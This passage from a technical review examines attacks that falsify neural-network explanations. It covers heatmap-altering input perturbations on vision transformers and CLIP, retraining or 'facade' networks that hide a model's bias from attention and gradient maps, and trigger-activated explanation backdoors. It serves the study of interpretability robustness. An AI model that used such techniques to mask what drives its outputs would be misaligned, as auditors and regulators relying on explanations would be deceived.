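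The third term acts on the AttnLRP heatmap. Zheng and colleagues first compute the heatmap of the clean image and call the patches with the highest relevance the key patches. All the others count as background. If $R(p)$ is the relevance of patch $p$ in the altered image, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LRP}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{p\,\in\,\text{key}}R(p)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{p\,\in\,\text{background}}R(p)$$

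Minimising it moves relevance from the object to the background. The search takes 12 steps and may change each pixel by at most 16/255 of the full range in total. This limit is eight times the one Repetto and colleagues used to attack AttnLRP on medical images.

The test set was 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class, which all the networks classified correctly before the attack. Zheng and colleagues computed the perturbations on one transformer and then tested the altered images on 11 other networks. They counted an attack as successful if the other network misclassified the image, regardless of the heatmap. The table gives some of the success rates for perturbations computed on the transformer CaiT-S, next to those of FDAP, an earlier attack that disrupts a transformer's internal features.

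| Network tested | Type | A-SAGE | FDAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | transformer | 79.4% | 16.7% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 91.2% | 54.7% |
| TNT-S | transformer | 81.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 49.7% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 41.2% | 34.8% |
| Mixer-B/16 | neither | 57.7% | 56.7% |
| ResMLP-24 | neither | 82.3% | 71.8% |

A-SAGE's lead over FDAP is large on the transformers and small elsewhere, which is consistent with it exploiting something that transformers share. But it fooled ResMLP-24, which has no attention, as often as it fooled TNT-S. The results also depend heavily on the network used to compute the perturbations. When Zheng and colleagues used ViT-B, FDAP did better on every network, and A-SAGE's rate on ResNet-50 fell to 21.6 per cent. They suggest that ViT-B's attention is already diffuse, which would limit the effect of the entropy term.

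The two explanation terms contribute only a modest part of the transfer. With DeiT-Dis, another version of DeiT, as the starting network, the classification term alone achieved an average success rate of 76.0 per cent on transformers and 30.6 per cent on convolutional networks. Adding both explanation terms raised these averages to 83.0 and 39.9 per cent. (The average for transformers includes DeiT-Dis itself, on which the full attack always succeeds.)

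Zheng and colleagues report the cosine similarity between the AttnLRP heatmaps before and after the attack. On the networks they used to compute the perturbations, it clusters around zero, so the new map has almost nothing in common with the old one. They conclude that the attack produces a coherent false explanation that appears to justify the wrong prediction. Low similarity is not enough to support this conclusion, because a map of random noise would also have a cosine similarity near zero. They also give no similarity figures for an ordinary attack that targets only the prediction, which might change the map just as much.

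A more basic problem is that the attack always computes relevance for the correct class. Someone who sees the wrong label "eggnog" would want the heatmap for "eggnog", but the third term acts on the heatmap for the correct label, "espresso". Lowering the "espresso" score would probably change this heatmap even without the third term, because relevance is computed from the class score.

The claim that the forged heatmaps carry over to other networks rests on one photograph of an espresso. Zheng and colleagues report that a perturbation computed on ViT-B makes that network focus on the froth and predict "eggnog". The same perturbation makes ConViT-B focus on the smooth round surface and predict "face powder", which is at least a plausible match. On DeiT-Dis, however, the attention only spreads into the background.

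### AdViT: a wrong prediction with a normal heatmap

A heatmap that suddenly highlights the background can reveal an attack, so an attacker who wants a wrong prediction may prefer to leave it alone. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, designed AdViT for this purpose. It minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+10\sum_i\left(g_i(f,x')-g_i(f,x)\right)^2$$

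where the sum runs over the parts of the heatmap. The first term pushes for a misclassification and the second penalises any difference from the clean heatmap. In the terms used for backdoors, A-SAGE resembles a red herring and AdViT a full disguise. Neither is an input attack in the usual sense, because the prediction changes.

A ViT normally classifies an image from the output of its last block. AdViT, by Abdukhamidov and colleagues, makes one addition for transformers, attaching the same classification head to every block and attacking all the resulting predictions at once, without retraining. It limits the change in each pixel to 0.031, about 8/255.

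The attacks targeted nine transformers from four families (DeiT, Swin, T2T-ViT and ViT), using 1,000 ImageNet images that the target network classified correctly with more than 70 per cent confidence. One of the two explanation methods, by Chefer and colleagues, multiplies relevance scores by attention gradients. The other, IA-RED², adds small trained modules to the network that score each patch and drop the uninformative ones.

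When the attacker knew the weights, every network misclassified every image. With Chefer and colleagues' method, average confidence in the wrong class ranged from 0.65 on DeiT-S to 0.98 on Swin-L. With IA-RED², confidence was lower on every network, from 0.36 to 0.95, so IA-RED² seems to restrict the attacker more. The clean and attacked heatmaps had an intersection over union above 0.8 on all nine networks.

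Perturbations computed on one transformer also fooled others whose weights the attacker did not know. They succeeded for 15 to 86 per cent of images, depending on the pair of models, and usually worked best within a family. A genetic algorithm improved these rates. It starts with a handful of altered images, repeatedly mixes the pixels of two of them, and keeps the result that comes closer to fooling the target. Against ViT-B and ViT-L, it raised success to between 82 and 100 per cent, with an average of 120 to 197 queries per image. Against four models accessed through online interfaces, it succeeded for 73 to 100 per cent of images, compared with 22 to 47 per cent without queries.

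The genetic algorithm uses only the classification, yet the heatmaps on ViT-B and ViT-L overlapped with the clean ones by about 0.8. The Square attack, which is also query-based but does not take explanations into account, left an overlap of about 0.4. This comparison, which has no counterpart in the A-SAGE experiments, shows that a wrong prediction normally disturbs the heatmap and that AdViT prevents most of the disturbance.

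The attack is easier to detect if someone checks a second explanation. Abdukhamidov and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of heatmaps, one from the method the attacker had targeted and one from the other method. It caught 75 per cent of the attacks, or 80 per cent when they also gave it the product of the two maps. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) had similarly reported that, for the convolutional network VGG16, an image altered to mislead one explanation method often failed to mislead another.

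### How far the conjecture holds

AdViT provides better evidence than A-SAGE that relevance-based heatmaps on transformers can be manipulated. Its attack changes the prediction but keeps the heatmap the same, whereas a faithful heatmap would normally change with the prediction. The unchanged heatmap is not necessarily false, since the object it highlights may still have influenced the wrong prediction. A-SAGE shows that AttnLRP maps can change completely, but only when the prediction changes too.

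Neither attack shows how much an AttnLRP map can change while the prediction stays the same. The medical experiments of Repetto and colleagues come closest to testing this. AttnLRP was fairly robust in those experiments, though the perturbation was much smaller.

In a related experiment, relevance propagation ranked second among five heatmap methods on ViT. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied an ordinary attack on predictions, limited to 8/255, to ViT, DeiT and Swin, then measured how well each method's heatmaps still matched the outline of the object in ImageNet photographs. On ViT, the share of correctly marked pixels was 0.65 for raw attention, 0.67 for rollout, 0.69 for Grad-CAM, 0.71 for relevance propagation and 0.73 for the method of Chefer and colleagues.

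There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The comparison includes no scores for clean images, so the methods that scored better under attack may already have been better before it. The same table gives ViT a classification accuracy that rises from 0.78 to 0.82 across the five methods, although computing a heatmap after a prediction can't change the prediction.

The conjecture therefore holds in its weaker form, that an attacker can steer relevance-based heatmaps on transformers by altering the input. There is no good evidence that these heatmaps are as easy to steer as those on convolutional networks. Testing this would require attacking both kinds of network with the same limit on pixel changes, keeping the prediction fixed and using the same relevance rules as far as possible.

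### X-Shift: the same prediction with a different heatmap

CLIP, an image–text model, uses one network to turn an image into a vector, called an embedding, and another to do the same for a text. During training, it learns to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of several texts, such as "a photo of a bench", and picks the text with the most similar embedding.

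The usual heatmap for CLIP compares each patch with the text in the same way. The score for patch $p$ is $z_p\cdot t$, where $z_p$ and $t$ are the embeddings of the patch and the text, both scaled to unit length. Computing these scores requires no gradients or separate explanation method, so the heatmap seems to show directly where the model detects the bench.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks these heatmaps with X-Shift. The attacker chooses a second text, such as "ground". The main loss raises the similarity between this text and the patches that match it best, and lowers it for the other patches. Another term requires each patch to match the chosen text better than any other text. A third controls how concentrated the scores are, and a fourth keeps the whole image's original label. In one example, CLIP still labels the photograph "bench",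 but the heatmap highlights the surroundings.

The patches' scores can change while the label stays the same because the two come from different vectors. In CLIP's vision transformers, the image's embedding is the final vector of an extra class token. The last layer computes this vector from the patches' vectors from the previous layer, so the patches' final vectors, which the heatmap uses, have no effect on the label.

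The attacker can change only the pixels, which affect both the embedding and the patch scores. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers to adjust. In ViT-B/16, the mid-sized CLIP model, keeping all 512 numbers of the embedding fixed places 512 conditions on a small change to the image, and choosing the scores of the 196 patches adds 196 more. Unless these conditions conflict, many small changes satisfy all of them, and how far the scores can move then depends on the limit on pixel changes. The attacker doesn't even need to keep the embedding fixed, as long as the same text still matches it best.

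Babadi and Karimipour compared the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. A lower value means a larger change.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

This measure makes the changes look larger than they are. If both sets contain the same number of patches and share a fraction $s$ of them, the overlap is $s/(2-s)$. An overlap of 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet means 62 to 71 per cent of the top patches stayed on top, compared with 84 to 93 per cent on Flickr30k. Abdukhamidov and colleagues took an overlap above 0.8 as evidence that a heatmap had not changed, though they compared highlighted areas rather than a fixed number of patches. Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker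 can manipulate these explanations "arbitrarily", which goes well beyond these figures. The figures also lack a random-noise baseline.

The evidence that the prediction stayed the same is also inconclusive. The largest change in any text's probability was at most 0.004 on every dataset. But in a comparison on two models, ordinary attacks that changed the label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061, so a change of 0.004 on ImageNet doesn't guarantee that the label stayed the same. X-Shift also rotated the embeddings of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 by about 36 degrees on ImageNet. In the two-model comparison, however, X-Shift kept the label on both models.

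The ordinary attacks in that comparison moved the heatmap further than X-Shift did, leaving overlaps of 0.06 to 0.38, against 0.23 and 0.50 for X-Shift. But they could change each pixel by up to 128/255, which is half the full range and 32 times the limit for X-Shift. The comparison shows that a much smaller perturbation can change the heatmap substantially without changing the label, but it doesn't measure how much X-Shift gains over an ordinary attack of the same size.

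An experiment that removed parts of the loss raises further doubts. The overlap was 0.79 with all the terms, 0.82 with the main explanation loss alone, and 0.72 without that loss. Removing the main loss therefore changed the heatmap the most by Babadi and Karimipour's own measure, although they write that it leaves the heatmap almost unchanged. One possible reason is that this version kept the term that pulls every patch towards the chosen text, so it was not a pure test of keeping the prediction.

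It is also unclear which concept's heatmap the overlap is measured on. The definition uses the map for the "target concept", which elsewhere in the paper means the attacker's text. A user who sees the label "bench" would look at the map for "bench", so a change in the map for "ground" might not mislead them. A-SAGE has a similar mismatch, since it manipulates the map for a class that the network no longer predicts.

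Perturbations transferred between CLIP models to varying degrees. Those computed on ViT-B/32 gave an overlap of 0.58 on that model, 0.59 on ViT-B/16 and 0.63 on ViT-L/14. Those computed on ViT-L/14 gave 0.47 on that model but 0.78 and 0.86 on the other two. Babadi and Karimipour also show changed heatmaps for three other explanation methods, but only as pictures. They note that these methods produce diffuse maps on CLIP even for clean images.

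According to their introduction, the attack needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture, but the threat model gives the attacker gradients, and the algorithm uses them at every step. Needing gradients is a small obstacle in practice for CLIP, whose weights are public. It would matter more for a model available only through an online interface. There, an attacker would need a perturbation that transfers from another model or a method like *eXIAA*'s, which uses only predictions and explanations.

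### What depends on the transformer

All three attacks follow the gradient of a loss, which works on any differentiable model. The parts that need a transformer are fairly small.

| Attack | What needs a transformer | What would work on a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| A-SAGE | the entropy term and AttnLRP's rules for attention | the classification term, and the heatmap term with ordinary relevance propagation |
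| AdViT | the two explanation methods, and probably the use of one classification head on every block | the joint loss and the genetic algorithm |
| X-Shift | the class token, which separates the label from the patches' final vectors | the losses, if the network gives each image region an embedding comparable with a text |

The first two attacks have direct convolutional predecessors. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) targeted heatmaps from relevance propagation and called them "attention", although the networks had no attention layers. AdViT follows ADV² and AdvEdge, which had the same two aims on convolutional networks. These two also worked on transformers, but less well than AdViT, which was adapted to transformers. When Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested the older attacks against the method of Chefer and colleagues, average confidence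 in the wrong class was between 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.65 to 0.98 for AdViT, which also kept the heatmaps closer to the originals.

That gain may come from applying the classification head to every block. In a standard ViT, all blocks output vectors of the same length, so an attacker can apply the final head to any of them. Layers in a typical convolutional network differ in size, so an attacker would have to train a separate head for each. Abdukhamidov and colleagues did not test this component by itself.

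The entropy term in A-SAGE had a clearer effect. With DeiT-Dis as the starting network, it raised the average misclassification rate on transformers from 76.0 to 79.9 per cent. Used alone, the heatmap term, which has a convolutional counterpart, raised it just as much, to 80.0 per cent. Attacks on attention may also fail to transfer between networks. *Patch-Fool* (2022) introduced an attack on the attention given to single patches. Vision transformers were more vulnerable to this attack than convolutional networks, but when Zheng and colleagues computed it on CaiT-S, it fooled ViT-B for only 7.1 per cent of images.

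X-Shift exploits a difference between CLIP's vision transformers and many convolutional networks. Those convolutional networks average their last feature maps over all positions before classifying the image, so the class score is the average of the scores at each position, plus a constant. An attacker who wants to keep the class score and lower one part of the heatmap must raise another part by the same amount. CLIP's patch scores have no such fixed total, because the label doesn't depend on the patches' final vectors. A transformer that averages its patches would have the same constraint as the convolutional networks, so the weakness comes more from the class token and the choice of heatmap than from attention. Babadi and Karimipour tested only vision transformers, although CLIP also exists with convolutional image networks.

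### Larger image–text models

Current assistants that accept images usually pass the output of an image network to a large language model. Research on attacking these assistants in 2026 has concentrated on their answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies attacks by goal, such as causing errors, bypassing safety rules, controlling the model or poisoning its training. None of these goals is to mislead someone who reads an explanation. Malik and Naseer (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also studied wrong and toxic answers. They found that attackers can attack the larger model through an image network such as CLIP, and that large-scale adversarial training on images and texts together was the most important factor in improving robustness.

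One attack designed to change a model's answers shifts its attention as a side effect. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested it on 14 models, seven of them closed. The attack perturbs the region that receives the most attention. This lowers attention there and raises it in the next most prominent region, which the attack then perturbs. An attention map of the altered image would therefore look different, but the attack was not tuned to make the map misleading or to keep the answer unchanged.

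No attack seems to have appeared by late 2026 that changes the heatmaps of an image–text model that writes its answers while preserving the answer itself. X-Shift may be hard to extend to these models because many of them give the language model the patch vectors instead of the class token. A perturbation that pulls the patches towards "ground" therefore also changes the input the language model uses to write its answer. An attacker would have to preserve a whole sentence, token by token, while changing the vectors it depends on.

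## Models built to give misleading explanations

A developer who changes a model's weights only has to do it once to change the explanations of all later inputs. An attacker who alters images has to compute a new perturbation for each one. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, reports that this takes about 90 seconds for ten images with a small convolutional network and Grad-CAM on a consumer graphics card.

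Developers may also have a stronger motive, which is to hide a model's bias. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe a hypothetical developer who finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and, instead of removing the bias, retrains the model so that its explanations no longer show it. A regulator can measure the model's accuracy on separate data but has no version from before the retraining to compare the explanations with. Heo and colleagues built such a model using a network with eight convolutional layers. Relevance propagation gave high scores to race and sex before the retraining but not after it, and the accuracy was essentially the same.

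### Retraining convolutional networks

For their main experiments, Heo and colleagues took three convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet and continued the training with an extra term:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{fool}}$$

The extra term measures how far the heatmaps are from what the developer wants. In one version, every heatmap should highlight the frame of the image, whatever the image shows. A second version lowers the scores of the most important pixels, and a third moves the heatmap's centre of gravity. A fourth swaps the heatmaps of two classes, African elephant and fire engine, in images that contain both.

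The changes carried over to images the networks had not seen in training. By thresholds that Heo and colleagues set themselves, the frame version succeeded against Grad-CAM on 89 per cent of validation images for VGG19, 97 per cent for ResNet50 and 82 per cent for DenseNet121. Swapping was harder. Against relevance propagation, it worked on about 95 per cent of images for VGG19, a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121. Across all versions, the networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy.

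The retraining might have changed what the networks rely on, in which case the new heatmaps could be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this for one manipulated DenseNet121 by disturbing parts of the images in the order of importance given by the heatmaps. The original network's heatmaps predicted the damage to the manipulated network almost exactly as well as the damage to the original. The manipulated network's own heatmaps did worse than a random order, so they were false.

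### Keeping attention off chosen words

In a transformer, a developer can also train the attention weights directly. Pruthi and colleagues chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\left(1-\alpha^{T}m\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ holds the attention weights, and $m$ is 1 for forbidden words and 0 for all others, so $\alpha^T m$ is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty is $4.6\lambda$ when that total is 99 per cent, $0.69\lambda$ at 50 per cent, and $0.01\lambda$ at 1 per cent. It applies only to the attention weights, so training still rewards the model for using forbidden words. For models with many heads, one version of the penalty averages over the heads. Another targets the head with the most attention on forbidden words, in case an auditor looks at heads one by one.

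They tested four classification tasks:

- Occupation: distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with words that reveal gender forbidden. Pruthi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender would help to predict the occupation.
- Gender: decide whether a Wikipedia biography describes a man or a woman, again with gender words forbidden. The labels came from the pronouns.
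- Film reviews: judge a review that comes with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. The whole review is forbidden.
- Reference letters: predict whether a graduate school accepted the applicant, with the applicant's rank and percentile forbidden.

BERT was the only transformer. The other classifiers were an LSTM with an attention layer and a simple model that applies attention directly to word vectors. Four other tasks, including translation from English to German, used only recurrent networks.

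The experiments also used a restricted BERT, in which forbidden and permitted words could not attend to each other in any layer. Only the class token, which feeds the decision, could attend to both, and the penalty applied to its attention. The manipulation should be easier in an ordinary BERT, where permitted words could absorb information from the forbidden ones and pass it on.

The table shows the results for $\lambda=1$, with the average over heads for BERT. All figures are percentages.

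| Task | Model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on the words, normal | Attention on the words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 50.3 | < 0.01 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 13.9 | < 0.001 |
| Gender | LSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | < 0.001 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 80.8 | < 0.001 |
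| Film reviews | LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 77.7 | 0.07 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 59.0 | < 0.001 |
| Reference letters | LSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 4.9 | < 0.01 |
| Reference letters | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 2.6 | < 0.01 |

The film reviews give the clearest evidence of deception. BERT can only guess without the review, but the manipulated BERT judged 90.6 per cent of reviews correctly with almost no attention on them. The evidence is weaker for the occupation task, the most realistic case, because gender words add only about two percentage points to BERT's accuracy. The manipulated LSTM did slightly worse on the reference letters than one that never saw the ranks, so it had probably stopped using them.

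The LSTM also lost 16 points on the film reviews. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lack the capacity to meet both demands. BERT is far larger and pretrained, so its success may have little to do with its transformer architecture.

The manipulated models compensated for the low attention weights in different ways. When Pruthi and colleagues set the LSTM's attention on gender words to exactly zero, it still classified over 99 per cent of the Wikipedia biographies correctly, because the vectors of neighbouring words contained the gender information. The simple model does not pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had made the vectors of the gender words much longer. An attention weight of 0.008 on a vector 100 times the normal length contributes as much as a weight of 0.8 on a normal one. The restriction on BERT prevents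 it from using the LSTM's method, but Pruthi and colleagues did not determine what it did instead.

### What people made of the explanations

Three graduate students judged highlighted biographies from the occupation task, 50 for each of three kinds of attention. With normal attention, they thought that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. With attention manipulated by Pruthi and colleagues' method or trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's, they thought it had influenced none. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the trustworthiness of the highlighting at 3.00 for normal attention, 2.67 for Pruthi and colleagues' version and 1.00 for Wiegreffe and Pinter's. Wiegreffe and Pinter's version usually puts all the attention on a single uninformative word, while Pruthi and colleagues' still highlights plausible words such as "medicine".

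Three judges is a very small sample, even though they agreed almost perfectly. All the explanations came from LSTMs with one set of attention weights per text, whereas someone auditing BERT would have 144 attention heads to examine.

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020), a larger study, tested a cruder deception in which the attacker changes what the user sees but not the model's weights. The study recruited 200 people online and kept the answers of 140. Each person saw 25 film reviews, each with a label and highlighted words from a convolutional network. Some of the labels were false, but the highlighting always supported the label shown. On a five-point scale, average agreement that the label was correct was 3.74 for true labels and 3.58 for false ones. The study had no condition without highlighting, so it is unclear whether the explanations persuaded people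 or people did not read the reviews carefully.

### A second network that dominates the gradients

Gradient maps of language models are harder to change by retraining. When Wang and colleagues tried an approach like that of Heo and colleagues in preliminary experiments, accuracy fell noticeably. They therefore kept the original classifier $f$ and added the outputs of a small second network $g$, which they call a facade:

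$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+g(x)$$

The facade gives every class almost the same score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if two classes score 2 and −1, adding 0.3 to both doesn't change the prediction. The facade's scores still differ slightly between classes, and its training makes these differences change steeply with the words the developer chose. Because the facade's scores are added to the original model's, their gradients add too, so the facade can dominate the gradient map with hardly any effect on the prediction.

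The original classifier was BERT, and the facade was a smaller transformer. One facade concentrated the gradient on the first word of the text, and another on stop words such as "the". Wang and colleagues also tried retraining BERT to reduce its own gradients before adding the facade. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the first word had the highest score.

| Task | Attribution | BERT alone | BERT with facade | Retrained BERT with facade |
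|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Gradient map | 8.3 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Sentiment | SmoothGrad | 7.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Sentiment | Integrated gradients | 2.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| Inference between sentences | Gradient map | 0.6 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| Inference between sentences | SmoothGrad | 1.1 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Inference between sentences | Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Question answering | Gradient map | 0.5 | 49.0 | not tested |
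| Question answering | SmoothGrad | 0.4 | 62.7 | not tested |
| Question answering | Integrated gradients | 5.6 | 5.6 | not tested |

Accuracy on sentiment was 92.7 per cent before the manipulation and 92.8 per cent after it, or 92.4 per cent with the retrained BERT. The manipulated and original models made the same prediction for 99 per cent of the sentiment texts and 98 per cent of the inference texts.

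A developer can also reuse a facade on a different task. Wang and colleagues trained one on sentiment, then added it to a classifier that relies on gender to distinguish surgeons from physicians. In the gradient map, the average score of gender pronouns fell from 15 per cent above that of an average word to 56 per cent below it. The bias was still visible in integrated gradients, where pronouns scored 43 per cent above average before the change and 54 per cent above it afterwards.

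Tests that delete words can also fail if they use gradients to choose which words to delete. Input reduction repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word until the prediction changes, and treats the remaining words as important. With the stop-word facade, the share of sentiment texts reduced to only stop words rose from 4.8 to 28.3 per cent. LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, so a facade should have almost no effect on them, although Slack and colleagues fooled them by other means.

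### Why integrated gradients held up

A function can be steep even if it hardly varies, as in this example:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

At the point (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 10), so a gradient map gives $x_2$ ten times the score of $x_1$, even though changing $x_2$ can shift the output by at most 0.01. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) add up the slopes along the way, and the rises and falls of the sine almost cancel. As a result, $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets $0.01\sin(1000)$, or about 0.008.

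Wang and colleagues explain the resistance by implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attribution. This can't be the whole reason, because the plain gradient map also meets it. The more important property is that integrated gradients add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. A facade's output barely changes between the two, so its scores must add up to nearly zero.

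That limits the total but not the individual scores. Suppose the sine depends on the difference between the two features:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin\bigl(1000\,(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$$

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are always equal. The sine stays at zero, but its slope is 10 with respect to $x_1$ and −10 with respect to $x_2$ throughout. Integrated gradients therefore assign 11 to $x_1$ and −10 to $x_2$, which add up to the correct total of 1. This distortion depends on the path. On the path to (1, 0.5), the sine oscillates and contributes less than 0.01 to either score. A facade of this kind would have to suit a different path for every text.

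The number of steps also matters, because software approximates the integral with a finite sum. In the first example, averaging the gradient at ten points (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) gives $x_2$ a score of about −1.74, larger in size than the score of $x_1$. Wang and colleagues used ten steps but found that other numbers made little difference, so their facades probably vary less rapidly than this sine. The results for SmoothGrad also suggest this, since averaging gradients over noisy copies of the text would cancel very rapid variation. On the convolutional network VGG19, Heo and colleagues found SmoothGrad much harder to fool. They had to give up about 10 per cent of top-five accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's top five predictions) to get convincing false heatmaps.

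The figure of 47.8 per cent for the retrained BERT shows how the protection can weaken. When Wang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the sentiment facade alone, the first word ranked highest in every text. The facade's scores already favoured that word but were too small to outweigh BERT's. Retraining probably shrank BERT's scores enough for the facade's to affect the ranking. Retraining had much less effect on inference between sentences, where the first word ranked highest in only 5.6 per cent of texts.

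### Backdoors in explanations

An auditor who looks at enough heatmaps may notice that they all highlight the frame of the image or the first word. A backdoor avoids this by leaving explanations normal until a trigger appears. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, built such backdoors into ResNet20, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images. They continued its training with the loss

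$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,d\bigl(g(f,x),r_x\bigr)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the heatmap $g(f,x)$ and a target $r_x$. For ordinary images, the target is the heatmap of the original network. For images with the trigger, it is whatever the attacker wants. The trigger was a small square in one corner that covered 1.6 per cent of the image.

In the simplest attack, the trigger changes only the explanation, which then shows a square whatever the image contains. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 91 to 92 per cent, compared with 91.9 per cent before the attack. On images with the trigger, accuracy fell to about 89 per cent for Grad-CAM and a propagation method, and to 82 to 87 per cent for gradient maps. One network could also respond to four triggers, each producing its own false heatmap.

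In the red-herring version, the trigger also changed the prediction to "automobile" for at least 99.6 per cent of images. False heatmaps with a fixed pattern came close to their targets, but those meant to show the reverse of the original heatmap were much less exact.

Wang and colleagues left open whether one model could fool every kind of analysis. Noppel partly answered this with a backdoored network whose trigger fooled three explanation methods at once. Baniecki and Biecek describe the reverse, a manipulated convolutional network whose Grad-CAM explanations are false unless a trigger restores the original ones.

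Researchers have run only preliminary tests of this kind of backdoor on transformers. Noppel's main experiments use image classifiers and an Android malware detector. Noppel also cites preliminary demonstrations on transformers in student theses, which attack attention rollout and a version of it that includes gradients, and expects the attacks to generalise with slight adaptation.

There is no obvious obstacle to training a transformer to give misleading attention rollout explanations. The attacker needs an explanation that can be differentiated with respect to the weights, and rollout can be, because it is a product of attention matrices. A backdoored model also has to learn two sets of explanations, but ResNet20, which is far smaller than BERT, learned both.

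The defence in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) may not transfer as easily to transformers. It relies on batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages stored during training. Most transformers use LayerNorm, which stores no such averages.

### Parallel heads and spare capacity

The heads of a facade fit easily next to those of the original model, but Wang and colleagues also showed that a facade doesn't need attention heads. When they combined an LSTM classifier with an LSTM facade, the first word had the highest gradient score in 81.2 per cent of texts, up from 2.1 per cent. The figure for BERT was 99.5 per cent, but the LSTM facade was also less effective by itself, at 96.0 per cent compared with 100 per cent for the BERT facade.

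Parallel heads make this manipulation more convenient, but there is no good evidence that they make it more effective. Any two networks with the same inputs and outputs can run side by side. LayerNorm even makes the manipulation harder in transformers, because it rescales all of a token's activations together, so two networks that shared one would interfere with each other.

Multiple heads make attention harder to audit. When Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT normally on the occupation task, gender words received 13.9 per cent of the attention on average, but 99.7 per cent in the head that attended to them most. An auditor who looks only at the average could underestimate how strongly some heads attend to gender, even if nobody has manipulated the model.

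A model's size may matter more than its attention heads. BERT kept its accuracy on the film reviews, but the much smaller LSTM did not. Among the convolutional networks that Heo and colleagues tested, swapping heatmaps worked best on VGG19, which has the most weights, and failed on DenseNet121, which has the fewest. These networks differ in many other ways, so a proper test would apply the same manipulation to transformers and older networks of equal size.

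## Language models: internal features and written reasons

Researchers who study large language models also rely on lists of the features active inside the model and on the reasons the model writes for its own answers. Attacks on classical models rarely targeted either kind of explanation. An attacker has to search for inputs that change a feature list, but a written reason can be misleading even without an attack.

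### Features and their labels

At each token, a language model holds an activation $h$, a vector of up to several thousand numbers that rarely mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

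Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. The function $\phi$ determines which features stay active. ReLU keeps all positive scores, TopK keeps only the $k$ highest, and JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold learned for each feature.

Training doesn't give the features names. In the standard procedure, researchers collect texts on which a feature is active and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They then check whether another language model can use the description to predict when the feature will be active on new text. The collected texts show what activates the feature but don't include similar texts that leave it inactive.

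In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss such texts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They tested a sparse autoencoder with a million features, trained on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Most features did well, but the selection had already excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of real examples.

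### Changing the features with one token

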